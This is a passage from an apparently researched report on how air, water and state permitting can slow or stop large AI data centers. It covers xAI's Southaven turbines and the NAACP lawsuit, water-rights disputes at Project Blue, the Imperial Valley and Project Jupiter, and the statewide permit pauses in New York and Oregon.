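The permanent plant does have an air permit, which MDEQ issued on March 10, 2026, for 41 turbines with a capacity of 1,200 megawatts. xAI applied only after it began installing the temporary units, so the review took at most a little over seven months. The complaint quotes emails between EPA and state staff about a "rush to get this permit finalized".

The NAACP and two local groups appealed the permit in April (NAACP, 2026). The Permit Board upheld the permit after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). xAI expects to finish the plant in early 2027, according to court documents cited by DeSoto County News.

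Southaven residents have also filed a proposed class action over noise from the turbines, as Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* reports. In November, Mississippi regulators released details of penalties against SpaceXAI for starting construction at Southaven without the required water permits. The company had told investors it might have to pay up to $6.1 million, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026).

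### The Clean Air Act suit

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter when regulators don't. On April 14, 2026, the NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in federal court in Mississippi. The NAACP alleges that the companies built the temporary plant without a state construction permit or preconstruction review, and without the required controls on formaldehyde, a carcinogen.

xAI's main defense is that the turbines are mobile. Federal rules do exempt some portable engines, such as a contractor's generator, if they stay in one place for no more than 12 months. But that exemption leaves out any engine covered by EPA's performance standards for stationary sources. Those standards cover all but small gas turbines, and they define a turbine as stationary if it doesn't move while it works, even when somebody has mounted it on a vehicle. The plaintiffs say that each of xAI's units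 weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

When EPA updated the standards on January 15, 2026, it repeated that turbines on a trailer can "still be considered stationary", as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. The law firm cautions that the parties may dispute whether a rule about performance standards also decides who needs preconstruction review.

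Five months later, on June 15, the Justice Department asked the judge to let it intervene on xAI's side and to dismiss the case. The Defense Department called the data center critical to national security and disclosed that the military had used Grok, xAI's AI model, in the Iran war (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). The Justice Department argued that the Constitution leaves it to the president's administration to decide when to enforce the law, and that EPA had already rejected the NAACP's theory.

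Greenberg Traurig saw a weakness in that argument. Enforcement discretion normally means choosing not to pursue a violator, but regulators had never required xAI to get the permit. Citizen suits also exist partly for cases where the government does nothing.

Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's request on October 19 and xAI's motion to dismiss on October 30. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan. According to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, she wrote that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but that this view did not bind the court. She also held that citizens who sue over harm to themselves are not exercising the president's powers.

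The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether xAI violated the Act, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes. It removes the company's best defense. Developers elsewhere can no longer assume that a favorable letter from a state agency protects them, although other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

The NAACP is also asking for civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a full year would cost at most about $45 million, or roughly 0.2 percent of the $20 billion that Governor Tate Reeves says xAI is investing in Mississippi. The total could be several times higher if the court counts violations separately, but a company trying to train a frontier model quickly might still accept the penalties to start early.

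An order to stop the turbines would be much more serious for xAI, because it could cut power to the largest AI site in the country. The NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction in May. Reeves warned that a shutdown would cause an "immediate and substantial disruption to the state's economy", DeSoto County News reported. The court postponed a hearing scheduled for August 24, according to Webull. If the permanent plant opens early in 2027, xAI may no longer need the temporary turbines by the time the judge rules.

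### Meta's gas plants in New Albany

Meta got permission first for the gas plants at its campus in New Albany, Ohio. The campus is near Columbus, in the area affected by AEP Ohio's pause on new connections. Williams, a gas pipeline company, agreed to build two 200-megawatt plants for Meta there, Socrates North and Socrates South.

In Ohio, a power plant of 50 megawatts or more needs a certificate from the state's Power Siting Board as well as an air permit. The board approved the Socrates plants in 2025. Its certificate overrides local zoning for the power plant, so a township or city cannot require its own approval. Local officials keep their authority over the data center itself.

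xAI gained about a year by not waiting. It had 18 turbines with a capacity of about 400 megawatts at Southaven within three months of MDEQ's letter. Williams announced its 400 megawatts in early 2025 and planned to have them running in the second half of 2026. Part of the difference is equipment, since trailer-mounted turbines need less construction than a permanent plant.

### Laws that let a large customer leave the utility

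Meta's arrangement raises a legal problem that xAI's does not. In most states, a company can generate electricity for its own use. But if another company owns the plant and sells the power, the seller may count as a public utility, even if it has only one customer. It could then need the utility commission's approval, or its sales could violate the local utility's exclusive right to sell power in the area.

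Several states changed their rules on private power supply in 2025. Ohio's House Bill 15 lets a large business buy power from a plant on its own land or next door, whoever owns the plant, as long as the electricity doesn't travel over the utility's lines. Under Utah's Senate Bill 132, new customers of 100 megawatts or more must first ask the utility for service, but can use another supplier if they can't reach an agreement. New Hampshire's House Bill 672 exempts suppliers from utility regulation if they stay completely off the grid.

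These laws weaken a utility commission's control over price and timing, because a developer who dislikes the terms can get power elsewhere. They don't waive the air permit, so an off-grid gas plant is more exposed than most projects to a statewide pause on environmental permits, such as the ones the governors of New York and Oregon ordered in 2026.

### Turbine supply, reliability, cost and gas

A developer with all its permits still has to obtain turbines. By 2025, the main manufacturers of large gas turbines had order backlogs of several years, which is one reason developers turn to smaller turbines and engines. Those are becoming scarce too, and supply problems have delayed xAI's permanent plant.

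Spare turbines can largely solve the reliability problem of running without the grid. Suppose a one-gigawatt campus has no grid connection and runs on 41 turbines of about 29 megawatts each, like xAI's permanent plant. It needs 35 at a time, so it has six spares. If each turbine is out of service 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, about two will be down on average. More than six will be down only 0.4 percent of the time, or 34 hours a year. The shortfall would usually be small, and the developer could handle it by slowing some of the chips.

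Training runs also put an unusual strain on a small power plant. Thousands of chips start and stop at the same time, so demand can rise or fall sharply within seconds. A large grid absorbs these swings easily, but an isolated plant needs batteries or similar equipment to smooth them out.

On-site power is expensive. When Williams announced the Socrates project, it put the cost at $1.6 billion, or about $4,000 per kilowatt. Entergy's three gas plants for Meta in Louisiana should cost about $1,400 per kilowatt, and the plant that North Carolina's regulators rejected would have cost about $2,000. The comparison is rough because the Socrates figure may include pipelines and other equipment. At $4,000 per kilowatt, a gigawatt of generation costs $4 billion. The chips for a campus of that size cost tens of billions, so a company can easily justify the expense if the chips would otherwise sit idle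 for a year.

Developers can raise money more easily than they can secure fuel. A gigawatt of small gas turbines running around the clock burns roughly 220 million cubic feet of gas a day, more than the daily use of a million average homes. At $4 per million British thermal units, a typical recent price, the gas alone costs about $330 million a year.

Few sites already have a pipeline with that much spare capacity. A new interstate pipeline needs a certificate from FERC, and one within a single state needs whatever approvals that state requires. Either approval process can take longer than installing the turbines. The reliability calculation above assumes that turbines fail independently, but a break in the only pipeline would stop all 41 at once. A developer can guard against that with a second pipeline, stored fuel or a grid connection, though with a grid connection it would still need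 the utility.

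## Can water permits stop a site?

When officials refuse water to a data center, the developer usually changes how it is cooled, and the refusal only sometimes stops the project. Developers can cool computer chips with little water if they pay for more electricity. A refusal is more likely to stop a project if it comes during construction, or if the developer cannot get even the small supply that every site needs.

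### Four kinds of permission

Most data centers buy water from a city or a local water district. A public supplier generally has to serve properties inside its territory on equal terms, much as an electric utility does, so it needs a valid reason, such as a shortage, to turn one away. It usually has no duty to serve a site outside its territory. A developer whose land lies beyond the city limits may have to ask the city to annex it, and elected officials have wide discretion to refuse.

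A water supplier that is willing to serve a site can also run short. Newton County, Georgia, where Meta has built a data center, is on course for a water deficit by 2030, according to a New York Times report quoted in Horwitt and Raffensperger's *Protect Your Water from Data Centers and Large Industrial Projects* (2026), a guide for communities that want to restrict such projects. Residents may have to ration water if the local authority cannot upgrade its facilities.

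A developer can avoid the water supplier by pumping groundwater or diverting a river, but it then needs a legal right to the water. State law defines that right, and the rules differ greatly between eastern and western states.

Evaporation leaves salts and other contaminants in a data center's cooling system, so operators regularly flush it. Discharging that wastewater from a pipe into a river or lake requires a permit under section 402 of the Clean Water Act, usually from the state's environmental agency. The agency can refuse the permit if the discharge would make the river or lake violate water quality standards. The developer can then treat the wastewater further, pay a city sewer to take it, or choose a cooling system that produces almost none. A developer who still needs the permit in Oregon can't get one for now, because the governor has paused water-pollution permits for data centers.

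Residents worry most about how much water data centers use, but their lawsuits have mostly concerned pollution, according to Arnold & Porter's *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026). In an Oregon case against Amazon, plaintiffs alleged that high-nitrate cooling wastewater helped contaminate their drinking water. A judge has preliminarily approved a settlement fund, reportedly worth $20.5 million, to improve access to clean water.

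Army Corps of Engineers wetland permits, issued under section 404 of the same act, are probably the weakest of the four controls. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court limited federal protection to wetlands with a continuous surface connection to larger waters. Arnold & Porter note that in January 2026 the Corps added data centers by name to its nationwide permits, which streamline approval for projects that do little damage. A developer with several hundred acres can also often place buildings away from the wetlands.

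### Eastern and western water law

Water law in eastern states began with riparian rights. Anyone who owns land beside a river may make reasonable use of its water, and in a drought all the owners cut back. Most of these states now also require a permit for large withdrawals, which in Georgia means those above 100,000 gallons a day. Officials consider whether the source can support the withdrawal and whether it would harm other users. They can refuse, allow a smaller amount, or require the developer to stop pumping when the river is low. If they refuse, the developer usually can't buy a neighbor's permit instead.

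Western states mostly follow prior appropriation, under which the first person to put water to beneficial use has the senior right. In a dry year, that person receives a full share before anyone with a later right receives any. On many western rivers, earlier users have already claimed all the water, so officials must refuse applications for new water, however useful the project.

Western law is stricter than eastern law about new water rights, but a rich company can try to buy an existing one. A western water right is property that its owner can sell separately from the land, so a developer can buy a farm's right and ask the state to change its use from irrigation to industry. Officials can refuse if the change would harm other right holders or, in some states, the public interest.

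Groundwater rules vary more. Texas largely lets landowners pump the water under their land, subject to local groundwater district rules. Arizona limits pumping in designated areas, including the one around Tucson. Developers of new housing subdivisions in those areas must prove a 100-year water supply, a requirement that does not apply to data centers.

An interstate compact bans most transfers of water out of the Great Lakes basin. A site a few miles outside the basin may therefore be unable to use lake water unless it is in a community that qualifies for an exception.

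### How much water a gigawatt needs

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. In an evaporative system, water carries the heat to a cooling tower, where part of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat this way evaporates about 1.5 liters. If the operator also flushes out one liter for every four that evaporate, total water use is about 1.8 liters, which the industry has long used as an average.

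A one-gigawatt computing load running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, it needs 15.8 billion liters a year, or about 11.4 million gallons a day. About a fifth of that, 2.3 million gallons a day, leaves as wastewater. The Border Chronicle's *As AI Data Centers Target the Water-Scarce Borderlands* reports that large data centers use up to 5 million gallons a day.

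Some large operators report using an average of about 0.2 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a one-gigawatt load would use about 1.3 million gallons a day. They cool with outside air for most of the year and evaporate water only in hot weather.

Many sites fall between these rates. The developer of a proposed 330-megawatt data center in California's Imperial Valley expects to need about 750,000 gallons a day for cooling, according to KPBS's *Imperial Valley data center developer files lawsuit seeking access to Colorado River* (2026). At full load, that is 0.36 liters per kilowatt-hour. The national average is about the same, at 0.37 liters per kilowatt-hour, or 2.3 million gallons a day for a one-gigawatt site. This average is calculated from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimates that American data centers consumed 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, as reported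 by The Border Chronicle, and used about 176 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity.

A developer can use much less water with a closed loop and dry cooling. Coolant circulates through sealed pipes, carrying heat from the chips to fan-cooled radiators. At Project Jupiter, Oracle and OpenAI's campus in southern New Mexico, each of the four data center buildings needs about 2.5 million gallons to fill the pipes once and no more than 1,000 gallons a year after that, according to Oracle's *Project Jupiter's water use* (2026). These are the company's own figures, but they are plausible for a sealed system.

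A data center with a "closed loop" cooling system can still consume water through evaporation. Some sites circulate coolant past the chips in a closed loop, then pass the heat to an evaporative tower outside. To find out how much water a site will use, an official has to ask how it releases its heat outdoors.

Dry cooling takes more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially on hot afternoons, when the operator may have to run chillers because radiators alone can't remove enough heat. Suppose air-cooled chillers remove four units of heat for each unit of electricity and evaporative chillers remove seven, which are realistic assumptions for hot weather. Removing a gigawatt of heat would then take 250 megawatts of electricity with dry cooling and 143 with evaporation, a difference of 107 megawatts.

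If the 107-megawatt gap lasted all year, the extra power would cost about $56 million at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The actual cost should be lower, because fans can provide most of the cooling in cool weather and newer chips tolerate warmer coolant. Either amount is small compared with the cost of the chips. Finding the extra power may be harder than paying for it, because the campus needs it when the grid has the least spare capacity. If the power comes from a plant that evaporates water for its own cooling, the developer has also moved some of the water use to that plant.

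### Project Blue finds another way

Project Blue is a $3.6 billion data center campus on 290 acres southeast of Tucson, Arizona. Its developer, Beale Infrastructure, originally wanted the city to annex the site and supply it with reclaimed water (treated wastewater). According to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue* (2025), the project would in return pay for a major expansion of the reclaimed-water system and use other projects to replace all the water it consumed.

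In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against the plan after months of public opposition. The vote denied the project city water, but the site was on county land and Tucson Electric Power could still supply it with electricity. Beale kept the site and changed the cooling technology. That change apparently led Amazon, the expected customer, to withdraw, according to Construction Reporter's *Giant Project Blue Project in Arizona Moving Forward*.

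The power agreement needed approval from the Arizona Corporation Commission, which regulates the state's utilities and voted 4–1 in favor in December 2025, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). Tucson Electric Power said the agreement would keep other customers from subsidizing the project, according to Oladimeji's *Project Blue in Tucson, Arizona Secures Utility Connection* (2025). The dry design probably increased the project's power use, but a state commission deciding on an electricity contract had little reason to revisit the city's objection to the project's water use.

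Work on the Project Blue site had begun by April 2026 (Schutte 2026, *Site Work Begins at Project Blue Data Center Near Houghton and I-10*). Construction crews also need water, for instance to keep down dust. In July a Tucson recycling and green-waste business stopped supplying them after a public backlash (Cree 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*), but work continued.

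The project now has its own wells. Their owner, Bobcat Tucson Water, has state permits to pump 96 acre-feet a year (Kunichoff 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*), which is about 31 million gallons, or 86,000 gallons a day. At 1.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, that would cool a load of about 7.5 megawatts, so the permits are enough for a large campus only if it uses almost no water for cooling.

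Beale told Kunichoff that it could complete the first phase by the end of 2028. The city's refusal has saved a lot of water and apparently lost Beale a customer, but it has not stopped the data center. Tucson also gave up an expansion of its reclaimed-water system that the developer had offered to pay for.

### A farm's water in the Imperial Valley

The Imperial Valley developer has had less success getting around a refusal. Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, led by the lawyer Sebastian Rucci, first planned to cool its 330-megawatt data center with recycled wastewater from the cities of Imperial and El Centro. KPBS reported that Rucci's law firm promised in a February 2026 blog post that the project would "not touch a single drop of the Colorado River". Both cities had already backed out of talks by then.

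In April the company asked the Imperial Irrigation District, the valley's public water and power utility, for 880 acre-feet of Colorado River water a year. The company had leased an adjacent 160-acre farm that used about as much. It proposed to leave the farm unplanted and send the farm's water to the data center, so the project would put no new demand on the river.

The district refused nine days later, according to TechRadar's *A 330 MW data center wanted to buy a farm*. The district relied on Regulation 21, a rule for small parcels that blocks new connections within 300 feet of a city's drinking water supply. It told the company to ask the city of Imperial for service instead, but the city had already refused and was suing to stop the project, according to Western Water's *Data center water fight heads to Imperial County court* (2026).

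On June 5 the company sued the district in county court, asking the judge to overturn the refusal and order the district to act (Beyond Borders News, *Data Center Developer Files Lawsuit Against Imperial Irrigation District*). The company argues that the district must serve land within its boundaries on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms (KYMA, *Data center developer sues IID for refusing water service in Imperial County*).

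It also says Regulation 21 does not apply to untreated water for industrial cooling, and that using drinking water for cooling would be wasteful under state law. Its eight-claim petition challenges a newer district policy that puts industrial applicants on a separate, slower track. Western Water reports that only two industrial projects have obtained water from the district in sixteen years.

The data center would take about 0.03 percent of the 3.1 million acre-feet a year that the district has rights to. A general shortage on the Colorado River is therefore a weak reason to refuse this one customer, particularly if an equal amount of irrigation stops on neighboring land. The company's argument about Regulation 21 also looks reasonable, since the district's answer leaves the site with no supplier.

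The fallowing argument is less secure. California law lets a water right holder keep water saved by leaving land unplanted and put it to a new use. But a California appeals court held in *Abatti v. Imperial Irrigation District* (2020) that the district holds the water rights, while the valley's farmers have a right to water service from it. The company may therefore have no right to move the farm's water without the district's consent. The company cites the same decision to argue that the district cannot permanently rank industrial users behind farmers.

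The case was still open in October (Bot Mutiny, *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review*, 2026). Winning it would not be enough to start building, because another judge has ordered the county to complete an environmental review first (Suzuki, *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*, 2026).

Rucci could presumably switch to dry cooling, as Beale did. On the assumptions used above, that would take about 35 more megawatts on a hot afternoon, which would also come from the irrigation district. The company has already accused the district of deliberately delaying its application for power. In Tucson, by contrast, the city council controlled the water but not the electricity.

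### New Mexico's supreme court restores a well

A dispute over groundwater for Project Jupiter did reach a decision. The developers arranged to buy water from Santa Teresa Capital's sod farm near the site. The farm already had permission to use up to 2,500 acre-feet a year commercially, according to *Project Jupiter will use more water than previously disclosed* (2026). That is about 2.2 million gallons a day, enough to cool nearly a gigawatt at the national average rate.

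The physical supply was less certain. In October 2025, some of the farm's wells were failing, and its owner applied to drill an emergency well (*Project Jupiter water use claim rankles opponents and supporters*, 2026). The state engineer's office, which administers New Mexico's water rights, approved the application that month. In *Project Jupiter water facts* (2026), Oracle wrote that "we are not drilling any new wells for the project". That may be narrowly true, because the farm's owner held the authorization, but the well supplied Oracle's construction site.

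Crews pumped more than 103 million gallons from the well between April and late August 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *New Mexico Supreme Court Asked to Stop Illegal Water Use* (2026). On August 20, the Center, a conservation group, asked the court to intervene, arguing that the state engineer had used an emergency procedure to skip the public notice and hearing that state law requires.

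Three days later the Supreme Court of New Mexico suspended the authorization (*Order*, 2026). In a separate case, it also halted a proceeding over the project's air permit. Neither order decided who was right (nm.news). On September 17 the court unanimously rejected both challenges (KUNM, 2026, *FRI*), and the site regained access to the groundwater (Kinsey, 2026, *Water can flow again for construction of massive Project Jupiter data center*).

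The suspension had lasted 25 days. The Center sued the state engineer again on November 19, this time in a lower court, and asked it to pause water use at the site until the state completes the steps it allegedly skipped (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026, *Lawsuit Challenges New Mexico's OK of Water for Project Jupiter Construction*). A petition to a state's highest court for an emergency order is hard to win, and losing one does not necessarily settle whether the state engineer acted lawfully.

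Public criticism had already changed the design. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Oracle replaced its planned gas turbines with fuel cells, which use far less water, after a newspaper said the project would need a million gallons a day. The company now says the cooling and fuel cell systems need about 11 million gallons in total to fill. That is less than a ninth of what the emergency well produced in about five months. If most of the well water went to construction, building the campus may take more water than many years of cooling.

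### When a refusal is final

Once a campus with dry cooling is running, it needs water for little besides kitchens, restrooms and a fire reserve. Oracle expects Project Jupiter's staff to use about 20,000 gallons of drinking water a day, which four 5,000-gallon tanker trucks could deliver. City officials can cause inconvenience by withholding a water connection, but a frontier training facility would be very unlikely to fail as a result.

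Supplying water by truck is harder during construction. The emergency well in New Mexico averaged about 730,000 gallons a day, or nearly 150 tanker loads. Most of the work can't wait for a long lawsuit to end, so an order cutting off the water at this stage can stop a project even if it has all the water it will need later. The order helps opponents only while they can keep it in force and the developer can't find another source.

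A refusal can also be final if other officials rely on it, as the commissioners of Hood County, Texas, did when they revoked their approval of the Fort Spunky campus. The developer could redesign its cooling, but it would need their approval again, and they have other reasons to say no.

The type of water law affects how easily a developer can find another source of water. In the East, if the city won't serve a site and the state won't permit a withdrawal, the developer may have no water to buy nearby, so it has to change its cooling system or leave. In the West, one farm can have enough water for a large campus, and the developer needs only a willing seller and the state's permission to change the use. The Imperial Valley is an exception because the irrigation district, not the farmer, holds the rights.

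SpaceX has proposed a $50 billion AI campus near Willcox, in southeastern Arizona, and faces questions about its water and power before a hearing on December 9, according to Migoya (2026), in *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center*. If the company can get enough electricity for dry cooling, objections to its water use are more likely to change the design than to block the campus.

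## Can a governor halt permits across a whole state?

A governor can tell state agencies to stop issuing permits, and in 2026 the governors of New York and Oregon did so for data centers. Neither governor can rezone a county's land or cut off a customer's electricity. But a large campus nearly always needs an air or water permit from the state, and a developer can't avoid a statewide pause by moving to the next county. The legality of the pauses is less certain, because legislatures set by statute when agencies grant permits. As of early December 2026, only one suit against a statewide pause, in Oregon, appears to have reached a court, and no judge appears to have ruled on it.

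### New York's Executive Order 62

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026. It directs New York's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to hold applications for discretionary permits to build or expand a data center of 50 megawatts or more. Kosek and Lee (2026) explain in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that the hold applies to new applications and pending ones that DEC had not yet declared complete. A developer whose application was already complete can proceed.

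The affected permits include those for wetlands, air, water and stormwater, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The threshold covers a data center's potential as well as actual power use, so a developer can't avoid the pause by starting a large campus at low power. DEC may also require any applicant to state in writing whether the project relates to a data center, and can treat the application as incomplete until the applicant answers.

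The order exempts facilities used mainly for research, higher education research, medical care, or the work of Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting*. An AI company might argue that training a frontier model is research. DEC could reply that the facility's main purpose is to make a product the company sells.

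The pause ends when another agency, the Department of Public Service, completes a generic environmental impact statement, which studies a whole class of projects instead of a single site. Hochul has said this will take about a year. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that the order has no fixed deadline, while Kosek and Lee write that the study is due within 12 months but call the one-year figure a target. Either way, the pause continues if the department is late. In a related proceeding on connecting large loads to the grid, the department's staff have until February 12, 2027, to publish their proposals.

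Hochul relied on her authority over the state's executive departments, not on a new statute. The order doesn't apply to local governments, which can still approve site plans, grant zoning relief and issue building permits. A developer who needs a year or more for local rezoning may lose little time if the pause ends on schedule.

The order also helps towns bargain. It directed the state's economic development agency to write a framework for the benefits localities can seek from developers, and in its first outline the agency suggested $1 million per megawatt, according to Greenberg Traurig. For a one-gigawatt campus, that would be $1 billion. The one-time payments in Saline Township's settlement with Related Digital came to about $10,000 per megawatt, a hundredth as much. New York's figure is only a suggestion, but if towns adopted it, it could matter more to a developer than a year's delay.

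New York's order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests in the state grid operator's queue as of May 2026, more than 8 of which arrived in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). As in Ohio, much of this demand may have been speculative.

### The bill Hochul did not sign

Six weeks before the order, New York's legislature had passed its own moratorium, the Responsible Data Center Development Act. The vote on June 4 was 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The yes votes in both chambers were just above the two-thirds of members needed to override a veto.

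Hochul had been unenthusiastic about the idea. "This is a local decision for municipalities," she told reporters while the bill was moving, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction*. Her staff told Axios that when she changed her mind, she chose an order because it was faster, and that the bill raised complicated policy questions that needed more negotiation. The bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, expected the talks to cover clearer guidelines for public hearings and said she was "really supportive" of Hochul's approach, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026).

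The bill would pause DEC permits for one year for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. It exempts projects that have started construction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*. It would also place lasting duties on data centers, covering energy efficiency, labor, electricity rates and benefits for host communities. A frontier training facility is far above both thresholds, so the lower one makes no difference to it. The lasting duties would matter more, as would the legislature's approval, because a developer could no longer argue that the governor had acted without it.

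Hochul had not decided on the bill by September 2 (Hughes 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*), and she does not appear to have signed or vetoed it since. The bill fails if she vetoes it, or if the legislature delivers it to her after adjourning and she leaves it unsigned for 30 days (Mintz 2026). She could also sign it in return for a promise from lawmakers to amend it next year, a kind of deal she made on at least five of the 61 bills she decided in November (Clark 2026, *Full list*).

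### Oregon starts with state land

On September 8, 2026, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, told every state agency to stop work on requests to use or buy state property for data centers. Her office's announcement, *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*, lists requests for easements, rights-of-way, leases, rentals, land-use permits, sales and transfers. The pause runs through July 1, 2027, unless the governor or legislature acts sooner.

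Kotek announced it at a rally for a statewide moratorium. "This is what I can do right now under Oregon law," she told the crowd, according to KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026). She said she wanted the legislature to pass a full moratorium in 2027.

The state can legally decline to make new deals on its own land, as any landlord can. A full moratorium would go further by forbidding private owners to build on their own land and stopping counties from approving projects, and Kotek has repeatedly said that only the legislature can do that. Few developers wanted state land, however. The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026) reports that, according to Kotek's office, no agency was considering a data center on state property at the time.

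The September pause did affect companies that lay fiber-optic cable along state highways. The Oregon Department of Transportation put at least 20 permit applications on hold, nine from Zayo, nine from Lumen and two from Intermountain Infrastructure Group. The department said the large amount of conduit the companies wanted to bury suggested a link to data centers. It asked them to explain what each project was for but set no deadline for their answers, according to OPB's *Fiber, broadband projects by Oregon highways on hold* (2026). Such cables also carry ordinary internet and phone traffic, so the hold could slow broadband projects that have little to do with AI. It could also affect frontier training if a company wanted to link several data centers for one training run, which takes a lot of cable capacity.

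### Oregon pauses pollution permits

On October 9 Kotek went further. In a letter to Leah Feldon, director of the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), she ordered a halt until July 2027 to all air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers. DEQ must also stop processing requests from cities and counties to renew or change their wastewater permits to accommodate data centers, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). Otherwise, a data center could get around the pause by sending its wastewater to a city sewer, since it would then need no discharge permit of its own.

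Most large data centers need these permits before they can be built, on public or private land, so the letter achieved most of what Kotek had said she lacked the power to order. Her office says the permits are within DEQ's "administrative authority", as quoted in OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026). On this view, she told an agency under her supervision to wait before deciding, and the ban on building without a permit comes from existing law rather than from her.

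Kotek wrote that the pause would give her time to consider her data center advisory committee's recommendations and allow for new laws in the 2027 session. After nine months, the committee had produced a 20-page report of preliminary lessons and questions instead of the cost-benefit analysis it was supposed to write. Nearly two-thirds of likely voters favored a temporary ban in a poll for OPB, the state's public broadcaster. Kotek was a few weeks from an election, and her Republican opponent also supported a moratorium.

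The pause is less strict in practice than in the letter. A DEQ spokesperson told OPB that the agency keeps working on a draft permit until it is ready for public comment, and only then stops. A developer who applied in October and whose draft takes six months to write would lose perhaps three months instead of nine.

Amazon, which has more than a dozen large data centers in two eastern Oregon counties, has the most to lose. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at its cloud division, complained that Kotek had acted abruptly, without consulting the workers, businesses and towns affected. He said the pause would eliminate thousands of construction jobs and halt billions of dollars of investment. The company needs an air permit for a proposed campus in Boardman, and Oregon Rural Action, a group that wants a three-year moratorium, expects the pause to affect it. Residents had already been sending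 DEQ comments on the permit, so it may be far enough along for the pause to stop it.

### Umatilla declares an emergency

The city of Umatilla, Oregon, has more than 20 data center projects operating or under development, about a fifth of the state's total. On October 20, five of its six council members voted to declare an emergency "due to the threat of widespread financial loss". Oregon law allows a city to declare an emergency over financial loss, according to Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency — Over a Permitting Pause* (2026).

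City officials estimated that the pause would cost $2.5 million a year in taxes and $12 million in water infrastructure. But staff also told the council that the city's reserves were healthy, and the more immediate problems they described were greater difficulty selling bonds for a new police station and delays to the city's master plan. In practice, the declaration mainly authorized the city manager to go to court. It does not oblige DEQ to do anything.

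Some cities with data centers objected, but OPB reported in October that officials in Hillsboro, the state's main technology hub, welcomed the effort to slow and regulate construction.

On November 11, Umatilla and the surrounding county asked a state circuit court to make DEQ resume processing the permits. They claim that the freeze threatens more than $1.2 billion of investment under negotiation. Their main legal argument is that Kotek's directive, which they call a "categorical suspension", exceeded her authority. She did not amend, suspend or repeal any of DEQ's rules, so in their view the agency must still judge each application on its merits, according to OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026).

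The state may argue that the city and county are the wrong plaintiffs, because the data center companies apply for most of the permits. Lost tax revenue is an indirect injury to the local governments. The city or county has a more direct complaint about the halt on municipal wastewater permits if it has an application pending.

### Maine's governor vetoes a moratorium

Kotek says Oregon needs legislation to halt permits, and Maine's legislature passed such a bill in April 2026. LD 307 would have imposed a moratorium until November 2027 on data centers larger than 20 megawatts. It would have stopped local governments as well as state agencies from issuing approvals, which neither New York's order nor Oregon's letters do. It would also have created a council to study data centers.

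Governor Janet Mills vetoed LD 307 on April 24, although she wrote that "a moratorium is appropriate" given what large data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states (Office of the Governor of Maine, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*). She objected that the bill did not exempt a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, where a boiler had exploded in 2020. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had all asked her to protect the project. In her veto message, Mills (2026) said she would have signed the bill if it had included the exemption, which lawmakers had voted down.

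The legislature sustained the veto. Supporters were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Mills then created the study council by executive order, according to the Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*. She did not order a pause on permits, although Hochul and Kotek later did. Mills and most legislators said they wanted a moratorium, but a single project with local support was enough to defeat it.

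### How a developer could challenge a pause

Early suits over data center moratoria have mostly targeted local governments. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes cases against counties in Texas, North Carolina and California but none against New York's order. A developer suing a governor could make three arguments under state law, apart from any federal claims.

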